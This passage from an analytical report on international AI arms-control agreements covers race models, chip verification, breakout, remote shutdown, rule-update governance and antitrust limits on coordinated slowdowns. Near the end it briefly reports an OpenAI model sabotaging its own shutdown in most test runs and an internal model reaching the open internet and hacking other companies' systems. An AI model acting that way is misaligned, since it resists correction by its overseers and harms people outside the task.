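The paper illustrates the pattern with four historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles. The United States thought it was far behind and built its own missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, gave the United States accurate information about a close rival and set off the space race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race, and most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and each has other possible explanations.

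A wide gap does not always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a risky technology over time and choose when to deploy it. Each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Closely matched states may hold back, because each can hope to reach a version that is both powerful and safe. A state that is very far behind gives up. The danger comes from a state that is behind but still capable and badly wants to stop its rival from winning, because taking more risk is its best remaining chance. The leader may then take more risks to finish first. In such a race, the chance of disaster falls if the laggard catches up.

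The states in this model always know each other's position, so better information about capability would not solve the problem. But neither model includes an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could have a different effect if states could make their conduct depend on what their rivals do. A verified agreement works this way. Devices that certify only compliance would also avoid much of the difficulty.

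### False alarms

In Aarne and Petrie's model, states detect real breaches but never get false alarms. Real monitoring would also produce false alarms. For example, AI chips often break, and a broken chip that stops reporting looks much like a stolen one.

A state has less reason to comply if it expects its rival to accuse it of a breach anyway. If each monthly check had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years would be 45%. If a false alarm ended the agreement and started an even race, keeping the agreement would be worth 0.85 instead of 1, and the limit on *q* would fall from 0.74 to 0.63.

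An alarm is also weak evidence when cheating is rare. If a state thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival is cheating, and the check catches 90% of breaches, an alarm raises that chance only to 48%. A second alarm, from an independent check with the same accuracy, would raise it to 99%. If the state responded only when both checks gave an alarm, the chance of a false accusation in five years would fall to 0.6%. The state would still catch 81% of breaches, more than the 52% that the main example requires.

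This is a good argument for several layers of verification, as Baker and colleagues propose. But the layers have to be independent, and two sensors are not independent if they both misread the same power failure. The second check also takes time, which gives a developer that is actually cheating a longer head start.

### Small breaches and believable responses

The model allows only full compliance or a breach that ends the agreement. Aarne and Petrie recognise that real conduct ranges from refusing a single inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. They think a state's skill in handling the cases in between could decide whether an agreement lasts, but doubt that including these cases in the model would overturn their main findings.

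Small breaches could undermine the agreement, because a state would not want to end it over any one of them. Suppose a violation raises the cheating state's chance of winning a later race from 50% to 52%. The other state would get a payoff of about 0.65 by starting the race, compared with nearly 1 if it ignored the violation. The cheating state could then do the same again. After 13 such violations, its chance of winning would be 76%, above the 74% limit, and it would gain by starting the race itself.

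Miles Brundage, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, recommends a range of responses, each with a clear trigger, including tariffs, visa restrictions, limits on chip sales and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. A state might believe a threat to stop its chip deliveries even if it would not believe a threat to end the whole agreement.

The main penalty for a serious breach is a return to racing, which deters a breach only if the other side can still race effectively. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The leader shares its older discoveries with the laggard, the laggard does no research of its own, and if either side breaks its promise, both race. In one example, the bargain works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard only one discovery behind would rather race, and when the laggard is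 three behind, the leader has too little to fear from a race and stops sharing.

Regular payments to the laggard would fail for a similar reason, because a leader that pulled far enough ahead would stop paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat. Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can survive imperfect monitoring. They suggest that the chance to cheat a little might even help by making laggards more willing to join. Large-scale cheating would probably require hiring and purchases that the leader could see.

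### The breakout problem

A breakout is a rapid move from apparent compliance to a lead that the rival can no longer overturn. If a developer can complete one before others detect it and respond, its chance of winning approaches 100%. With *V* at 1.5, only a risk of catastrophe above one third would then deter the developer from cheating.

In Gan's main example, each country must have at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance. With less time, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. If two countries are equally capable, a cheater does not have to catch up first. An agreement between them therefore holds only if a decisive advantage requires a lead of at least 6.9 months, and nobody knows how long a lead it requires.

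A breach of a given length may also matter more as AI improves, because AI systems can speed up AI research. In Gan's model, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The formulas imply that the first three months cover about 4% of that distance and the last three about half. A three-month breach could therefore matter little at the beginning but decide the race near the end. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause development at the top of this scale from 2035 to 2040, whereas cooperation in Gan's main example lasts less than 19 months.

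Aarne and Petrie reply that detection could be almost immediate. This is persuasive for declared chips, but a hidden data centre sends no reports, and intelligence agencies might take months or years to find it.

The time needed to build data centres could provide some warning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. The paper therefore considers requiring states to give four months' notice before they withdraw. About a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. But notice helps only if the departing state still has to build something, and under a verification-based agreement it would already have large clusters. An agreement with a fixed end date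 has a similar weakness, because developers who expect it to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race.

A state that cheats and gains a large lead could also slow down to reduce the risk. Suppose *V* is 1.5 and the risk from a race is 40%. The model implies that a state would not defect even if it were certain to win, because its expected payoff would be only 0.9. But if it could slow down enough to cut the risk to 10% and still win 90% of the time, its expected payoff would be 1.22. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model leaves out this option and therefore makes some weak agreements look more stable than they are.

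### Outsiders and divided governments

The model has two players, each a single decision-maker. A real government might not know that one of its agencies or laboratories was cheating, and its rival could not easily tell a rogue project from official policy. Ending the agreement would then punish a government that had tried to keep it.

A third state could also take advantage of the others' restraint. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a state outside the agreement that starts far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit, and roughly catches up with the leading members. Suppose such a state has a 10% chance of winning if the two members wait, but no chance if they race. The agreement is then worth 0.9 to each member, and the limit on *q* falls from 0.74 to 0.67. If all the countries that make advanced chips joined, they could reduce this risk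 by refusing to supply outsiders. The problem is greater among companies because there are more of them than leading states, as a later section discusses.

### Do verified safety measures lower the risk?

In Aarne and Petrie's model, cooperation removes the entire 10% risk of catastrophe. If the agreed measures removed only half of it, keeping the agreement would be worth 0.95 and the limit on *q* would be 0.70. If they removed none of it, the limit would be 0.67, the same as for a state that sees no danger. The agreement might still hold in that case, because contented states dislike gambling on a race, but it would not make anyone safer.

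Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. In Gan's model, a year of such research at the normal rate makes AI at every later level of ability about 64% less dangerous. Gan chose the 64% figure to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a system of safety assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

One-sided measures can even increase the overall risk. When Gan imposed a monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country alone, that country's AI became less likely to cause a catastrophe, but global risk rose. The ceiling slowed the leader late in the process, so the follower could catch up while both had very powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are more dangerous when the loser's work can also cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own caution. Both results are reasons to verify the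 weaker side's safety measures as well as the leader's.

Improvements in safety can also lead states to take more risks. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is low and one state is a step ahead. When the most powerful version of the technology has a 21% risk of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back, and the formulas imply that the race ends in disaster about 4% of the time. If research cuts that risk to 16%, both states deploy as soon as they can, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17%. Once the technology is safe enough that states would deploy it anyway, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

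An agreement could prevent this effect by verifying when states deploy a model as well as how they test it. An agreement that shared safety research but let each side decide when to deploy would lack that protection.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The failure of several assumptions together can be serious even if each failure would be tolerable on its own. If losing is worth 0.5 and the agreed measures remove only half of the 10% risk, the limit on *q* falls to 0.56, and the required detection rate rises from 52% to 89%. Table 14 ranks the assumptions by how much the conclusion depends on each. The order is a judgement, but the speed and credibility of the response belong at the top because without them a cheat would usually win.

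**Table 14. Assumptions behind stable cooperation, most important first**

| Assumption | A possible failure | Effect when *V* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.1 | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short breach is not decisive | The cheat wins before its rival can respond | *q* approaches 1 and the agreement fails | Very high |
| The rival will respond to a serious breach | It prefers to let the cheat go ahead | Cheating pays and the agreement fails | Very high |
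| Losing is as bad as a catastrophe | A loser keeps 50% or 80% of what it has | The limit on *q* falls from 0.74 to 0.61 or 0.44 | High |
| Detection is reliable and timely | The rival catches less than 52% of cheating in time | The agreement fails | High |
| Verified measures reduce the risk | They have no effect | The limit falls to 0.67 and nobody is safer | High |
| Both sides see the same risk | One side sees none | Its limit falls to 0.67, or to 0.50 if it also values winning at 2 | Moderate |
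| There are only two players, each united | An outsider has a 10% chance of winning while they wait | The limit falls to 0.67 | Moderate |
| There are no false alarms | Monthly checks are wrong 1% of the time for five years | The limit falls to 0.63, but a second independent check almost restores it | Moderate |
| States either comply fully or break the agreement | Small breaches add up | Little change if responses are graded | Low |
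| Knowing more about a rival is calming | Monitoring reveals a close race | The risk may rise or fall | Low if devices certify only compliance |

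## What would verification reveal, and who could abuse it?

A state that has to admit inspectors may not see better detection as a benefit, although the models in the last few sections mostly treat it as one for both sides. Access that convinces a rival that nothing is hidden in a data centre may also help the rival sabotage the building, copy the work inside, or judge how far behind the data centre's owner is.

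In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. They ask why rivals rarely agree to keep the same balance of power at a lower cost, given that arming is expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016). Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

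In a model of arms control, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, which sets a minimum level of access. Access also has a maximum, above which the monitoring state would learn so much about its rival's weaknesses that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

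The main example in Aarne and Petrie's model can illustrate this for AI. With *V* at 1.5 and *p* at 0.1, inspectors have to catch at least 52% of cheating in time, and a state keeps the agreement only if breaking it would give it less than a 74% chance of winning. Suppose inspections that caught all cheating would also raise the inspecting state's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and that less thorough inspections would raise it proportionally less. An agreement could then hold at any detection rate from 52% to 80%. But if perfect inspections would make the inspecting state certain to win, the maximum detection rate would be 48%, which is below the 52% minimum, so no agreement could hold.

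In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring that revealed nothing except compliance would always allow an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. This is because the model assumes conflict always destroys value, so the two sides can divide what they save by avoiding it. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a race can be worth more to the two states together than an agreement, which is why even perfect detection fails when winning is worth more than about 2.2 times the present balance of power. Monitoring that reveals only compliance would therefore help only if governments see the race as wasteful.

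### When inspectors are also spies

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime. That is a bold claim about a war with several causes, but the captured recordings they cite show Iraqi officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

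The negotiators of the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles limited what inspections could reveal. The United States had first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device used under the treaty, which measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, because the two looked the same from outside.

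### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need more access to tell them apart. If the technology is widely used in the economy and the armed forces, each inspection is likely to expose other secrets. They rated 24 weapons technologies on both properties and examined what happened when states tried to limit them.

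**Table 15. How two properties of a technology affect arms control**

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements needed intrusive inspections, which states could tolerate | Cyber weapons, drones and, after 1970, space technology: almost no agreements |

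They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They expect AI to fall into the same zone, because military systems will resemble civilian ones and access to their inner workings could expose many other secrets. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what states develop. A state could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be too late in the case of a catastrophe or a decisive loss of power.

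An AI data centre is easier to monitor than AI in general. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of monitoring. They are big, fixed in place and dependent on a concentrated supply chain, but the same cluster may serve paying customers, intelligence agencies and armed forces.

A limit on the size of training runs would avoid part of this difficulty. It would apply to military and civilian runs alike, so inspectors would only have to tell large runs from small ones. But everyone would give up the civilian benefits of larger runs. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have made limits on mechanised forces easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The limit would not solve the other part of the problem, because inspectors would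 still be entering buildings full of unrelated secrets.

A technology's position in the table can change. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets looked different, and the superpowers agreed on limits without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreement to this change in the rockets, while Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better spy satellites. Neither change required either side to open its bases. Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) would have to allow verification with similarly little access to data centres, which satellites cannot see into.

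### How secrecy and doubt feed each other

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would keep either side from being taken by surprise, without capping the runs. Daley thinks that even this could get trapped in a loop. Fear of spying leads each state to restrict access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying.

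His main example is the 1963 negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed on-site inspections. The Soviets offered three a year and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than figures scientists had derived from the seismic evidence. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive checks.

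Technical arguments can keep such a dispute going. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, and opponents of a test ban treated this as proof that nobody could verify one. Supporters replied that muffling a test would be difficult and that a state caught doing it would face severe consequences. Negotiators on AI would face similar questions about how small a secret run monitoring must catch and how quickly it must do so. The 52% detection rate in the example above is enough for a state that calculates as the model assumes, but a legislature might insist on 95%.

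Better monitoring technology could reduce the access an inspected state is willing to give. An AI system that is good at spotting a forbidden run will also be good at extracting secrets from the same data, and a rival can store the data until it has a better system. The inspected state has to allow for the worst case when it decides how much access to give.

Daley gives no estimate of how strong this effect is, and the 1987 missile treaty is a counterexample. The United States reduced its demands for access, and Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. Daley proposes that the two sides test monitoring equipment together before they negotiate limits, with independent teams measuring what the equipment detects and what it leaks. An international group of seismologists and other scientists did comparable work for a later test-ban treaty, but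 the work took two decades. Daley expects joint testing to slow the loop rather than break it.

### Can a device answer only yes or no?

Advocates of hardware-enabled mechanisms reply that a chip only has to reveal whether its owner has complied. Aarne and Petrie argue that such devices could help resolve the trade-off between transparency and security. The owner would always know what it was proving and could refuse an improper request.

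Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot when combined. If the verifier could choose a new limit for each question, ten answers could narrow the developer's total to about a thousandth of the original range. The parties could prevent this by fixing the questions in advance. The information revealed by the pattern of certificates is harder to hide. Daley points out that their timing could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that outages could show how reliable a country's chips are. A rival could combine these clues with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements.

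If the device returned a "no", the other side would also want to know whether the developer had cheated or a sensor had failed. The device could not show which, and finding out would probably require the access it was meant to make unnecessary. Privacy is therefore easiest to protect when everyone complies and the equipment works.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this approach on a small scale. Schnabl and colleagues certified a safety test on a model with 8 billion parameters without showing the model to the auditor. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which means releasing no more than a check requires. The researchers measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but did not test the method across a whole treaty or against a hostile state.

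OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, a related commercial system, automatically reviews confidential material and releases only predefined safety signals. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) warns that even restricted outputs can reveal more private information than intended, and argues that users should be able to inspect each disclosure. A treaty could give developers the same right, and the gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues would let them use it.

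Zero-knowledge proofs would offer privacy without a trusted device, but they still require far too much computation for large models. They may also face a more basic limit. Ideally, checking a proof would be much quicker than repeating the original computation, but *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites a 2025 result showing that this is not always possible when the computation relies on an "oracle", a source that it can query but not look inside. That limit applies even if nothing has to stay private. It doesn't rule out private proofs for AI, but it suggests that some of them will continue to require a lot of computation.

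### Back doors and remote shutdown

A chip that reports very little could still contain a hidden function. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules on exports to China. The agency cited calls in Congress for chips to report their location, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and disable them remotely. It gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained such functions.

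Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door for controlling them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that chips should never have back doors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would find ways to use them.

The denial could not settle the dispute, because nobody can reliably inspect a finished chip for hidden functions. The dispute also shows how easily a reporting requirement raises fears of a shutdown. A chip can support location checks without being able to switch itself off, but a Chinese buyer has to rely on the assurance of an American company, which the US government could pressure.

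Reber's objection is strongest against a secret switch. An off-switch agreed by treaty would be public, and both sides could examine its design. It would still be an attractive target, since anyone who stole the signing keys or found a flaw might be able to stop a rival's data centres during a crisis. An offline licence is less vulnerable to sudden misuse, because the chip keeps working until the licence runs out. But if a country needed a rival's signature to renew its licences every few months, the rival could blackmail it at each renewal.

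Governments could also use the mechanisms against their own citizens. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government which licensed every device would gain a great deal of power over individual users. They would put enforcement features only on specialised AI chips, not on personal devices. They think verification alone adds little to the surveillance governments can already carry out, partly because an owner can refuse an illegal demand. That protection depends on courts being willing to uphold the refusal.

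### Who could change the rules?

Under a ruleset-based agreement, whoever controls updates decides what the chips will run. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving a small group of "approvers", mainly major states, the power to sign new rules. Every approver would have to sign each update, which would expire after perhaps three months. If the group could not agree on a new version, a majority could extend the current one. Smaller states could share one approver's seat. Each of these safeguards has drawbacks, as does each alternative they discuss.

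**Table 16. Safeguards for rule updates**

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver must sign | Some states imposing rules on another | Changes are slow, and the state least worried about a risk decides whether to act on it |
| A supermajority is enough | One state blocking every change | The others can combine against one state |
| Updates expire | Owners keeping outdated rules | All the chips lock if the approvers cannot agree |
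| A majority can extend the current rules | One state shutting everything down by refusing to sign | States might secretly extend old rules for their own chips |
| Some computation is always allowed | A total shutdown, or censorship of small users | It is very hard to build, and small jobs may become dangerous |
| Rules can only become looser | New and abusive restrictions | Nobody can respond to a new danger or force owners to repair a security flaw |

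Major states would find supermajority voting hard to accept. If a change needs five votes out of seven, a state needs three votes to block it alone. (Aarne and Petrie's formula gives two, but the other five votes would then be enough to pass the change.) If a state had fewer than three votes, the others might slow down a type of chip that only it used, or make it share its technology in exchange for lifting a restriction. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. Some governments might still prefer a supermajority, as protection against any one country becoming too powerful.

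Vetoes are most dangerous when combined with expiry dates. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign the next update and wait for everyone else's chips to lock. Letting a majority extend the old rules removes this threat, but in a group of three, any two could still demand concessions from the third. Letting a single approver extend them would prevent that, but a state could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping the old ones in some of its data centres.

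Attestation would show that a chip was still running the old rules if the chip reported its software version, but a state could claim that chips that didn't report were lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that would not sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

Under the guaranteed baseline, a chip would run anything if it could confirm that it was in a small cluster with limited network connections. Approvers could also never withdraw permission for certain approved uses, such as running a model they had judged safe. Disagreements over new rules would then be much less harmful, because ordinary services could continue. Major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. The baseline would also have to allow for better algorithms.

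Operating licences raise a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to renew a licence, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This would protect each state from its rivals, but it would also make the licence almost useless against a state on the list, because a government that had hidden some of its chips could renew their licences itself.

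The choice in each case is between a system that a single state can obstruct and one that other states can use against a single state. An agreement based on verification avoids most of this problem because its devices do not block anything.

### The case against any AI arms control

Some critics think better safeguards would not address the main problem. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should not seek any such agreement with China. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party ignores it. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in advanced models and chips.

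Dodge and Hochberg object to verification because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change in what inspectors would count. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, based on one author's conversation with it.

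They also note that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles, that the Soviet Union violated arms agreements, and that the "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s spread nuclear expertise that some countries later used for weapons. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking machines, cloud access and talent, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

The phishing example is a good argument against trying to verify what people use a model for, but not against verifying a limit on the size of training runs, which leave physical evidence. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory and support arms control for military AI, make a similar distinction. Nuclear verification succeeded because experts could check physical measurements against agreed standards, and they acknowledge that no comparable method can yet show that an AI system is safe. A treaty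 would therefore be easier to verify if it limited compute than if it required models to be harmless.

The historical record is also more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Coe and Vaynman found that the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s restrained the building of large warships for more than a decade, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that later agreements eliminated whole classes of nuclear weapons. Versailles is better read as a warning about enforcement, which matters just as much for AI, than as an example of failed verification. British and French officials thought the inspections in Germany worked, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that other governments knew about the violations but lacked the will to act.

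As for political will, Dodge and Hochberg cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that meaningful arms control between such adversaries is impossible. But according to New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that leadership changes and domestic unrest can create uncertainty that makes agreements between adversaries possible.

The charge that China would cheat is the reason for verification, since states that trusted each other would hardly need it. If both sides used identical devices to verify declared chips, Chinese compliance would depend less on Chinese courts. The charge is stronger for hidden chips. A closed society has fewer journalists and whistleblowers, so the United States would probably have more difficulty finding a secret Chinese data centre than China would have finding an American one. The United States would then have reason to demand more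 access than it gave, which could start the loop that Daley describes.

Dodge and Hochberg are also right that a leader may have little to gain. Daley concedes that a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has no reason to give its rival warning. In Aarne and Petrie's model, such a country joins only if it fears a catastrophe enough or its rival offers concessions. Dodge and Hochberg do not weigh that fear against the benefits of speed, although they cite a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one.

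Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying China chips, would need much of the same machinery as a treaty. It requires knowing where the chips are and who is using them, and they admit that smugglers and cloud customers already get around the current controls. They cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. The United States can offer access to chips in exchange for verification now, but if those estimates are right, it will have less to offer each year it waits.

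## Does the reasoning hold for competing companies?

Aarne and Petrie's stability condition describes two players who answer to no court. An AI company has several rivals, answers to a government that can fine it, and sells to customers who can leave. Some of these differences make cooperation harder than it is between states, and others make it easier.

### More rivals, and a court above them

In the stag hunt of Table 2, a developer with only one rival cooperates if it is at least two-thirds sure that the rival will cooperate. If there are five developers and a single defector makes cooperation fail for the rest, a developer has to be about 90% sure of each of its four rivals, assuming their choices are independent.

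With more companies, winning is also worth more relative to what each already has. Suppose equal companies share a market and the winner of a race takes all of it. Winning is worth twice a company's present position if there are two companies, and five times if there are five. Assume, as before, that a company that cheats always wins unless its rivals catch it in time, in which case the race is even again. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the rivals must catch 89% of cheating to deter it when there are two companies, and 97% when there are five.

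Courts can make up for some of this. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, IFP argues that a government may already be able to enforce an agreement among companies on its own territory by threatening legal action, without new technology. But the penalty is limited because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a court took everything from each company caught in time, the required detection rate in the five-company example would fall from 97% to 78%. To lower it further, the government would have to prosecute executives or take the prize away from a company that had won by cheating.

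A court can also act against a company only if it has broken a law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. IFP points out that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which a model used inside the company reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. National laws also don't bind foreign rivals, so strict enforcement in the United States alone could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

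Customers and investors can respond within weeks, while an arms race between states usually takes years. This faster response hurts a company that delays a release for testing, but it could help cautious companies if buyers wanted proof of safety and left companies that could not provide it. How many buyers would do this is uncertain.

### What proof is worth, and who pays for it

A HEM could let a company prove a safety claim with a certificate like the one Schnabl and colleagues produced, which ties a test result to a particular model. IFP suggests that hardware could also certify that a developer had not trained a model on certain data, such as data useful for making biological weapons. A company gains little by leaving out such data if its rivals include it, but they might all agree to leave it out if each could check the others.

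If certificates were cheap and buyers cared about them, they could spread without an agreement. The company with the best result would publish it, the next best would publish to avoid being taken for the worst, and buyers would soon distrust any company that published nothing. Voluntary publication works best for risks that fall on the buyer. A bank will pay for proof that a model does not leak its customers' data, but it has less reason to pay for proof that the model would refuse to help a stranger make a pathogen. Reducing the second risk probably requires a law or an agreement.

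Chipmakers also have a commercial motive to adopt HEMs. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. A HEM could help Nvidia stop this and keep charging more for its data-centre chips. This motive might speed up adoption, but it would also give customers a reason to distrust the device. IFP doubts that the market will produce verification hardware in time and proposes a three-year public programme costing about $30 million.

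The fixed costs of compliance, such as dealing with auditors, keeping records and investigating alarms, fall harder on small companies. As an illustration, fixed costs of $10 million a year would add 1% to the expenses of a company that spends $1 billion and 20% to those of one that spends $50 million. New chipmakers might suffer most, because they would have to design the security features before they had sales to pay for them.

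O'Gara and colleagues would soften the effect by aiming the mechanisms at the few developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, not at start-ups and academics. Renting chips would also soften it, because a start-up would pay for the hardware through the rental price, in proportion to its use. However, a spending threshold gives a growing company a large new expense just as it begins to challenge the leaders. Dependence on certified chips could also strengthen the big cloud companies, some of which develop competing models.

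### What rivals may lawfully agree

Governments can agree to slow AI development, but competing companies that do so may be breaking competition law. The law treats an agreement between rivals to supply less, or to supply later, as a harm to their customers.

In September 2026, this became a practical problem within a week of Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in a federal court in California on 18 September. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement largely on a single day, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three publicly endorsed it. They object to what the complaint calls the "shortcut" of substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down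 by itself.

The complaint, filed under the main US law against agreements that restrain trade, the Sherman Act, draws on the companies' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and that Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also reject an exemption and call the request a ruse. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked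 contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law can already accommodate genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation or whether companies need clearer guidance.

HEMs could ease or worsen the legal problem, depending on what they report. Cartels often collapse because their members secretly sell more than they agreed to. A meter that showed each company's use of compute to its rivals would help a cartel catch such members, so a competition authority would have good reason to be wary of it. A certificate that a model had passed a safety test would reveal nothing about prices or output. The legal risk would be lower still if each company published its certificate independently, since even the plaintiffs in California accept that a company may decide on its own to be cautious.

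A company's promise to be careful only if its rivals are looks much more like an agreement. A legal requirement for every large developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything. HEMs could then report to the regulator instead of to rivals.

### When safe conduct spreads among developers

The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues have modelled how sanctions and rewards affect a group of competing developers. They use evolutionary game theory, in which each developer follows a simple strategy and tends to copy developers that earn more, so higher-earning strategies spread.

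*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) sets out the basic model, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) restates its payoffs for use with language models. In each round, a developer works safely and advances one step, or works unsafely and advances 1.5 steps. Safe work costs more, but unsafe work carries a risk, *r*, that the developer loses everything. The first developer to finish wins a prize, and developers that tie share it.

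When the race is short and the prize is large, developers who all work unsafely earn more than developers who all work safely as long as 1.5(1 − *r*) is above 1, because they finish 1.5 times as fast. Working safely is therefore better for the group only when *r* exceeds 33%. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals, working safely earns more only when *r* exceeds 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe work spreads even though all the developers would be better off without it.

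Sanctions and rewards matter most in that range. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2021), Han, Pereira and colleagues modelled developers that could pay to slow down an unsafe rival or speed up a safe one. At the speeds above, a safe developer can beat an unsafe one only if a sanction cuts the unsafe developer's progress from 1.5 steps a round to less than 1. When the risk is low, sanctions can do harm by suppressing fast work that would have benefited everyone. Rewards largely avoid this problem, as do the voluntary commitments in their later model, where only developers that break a promise can be punished.

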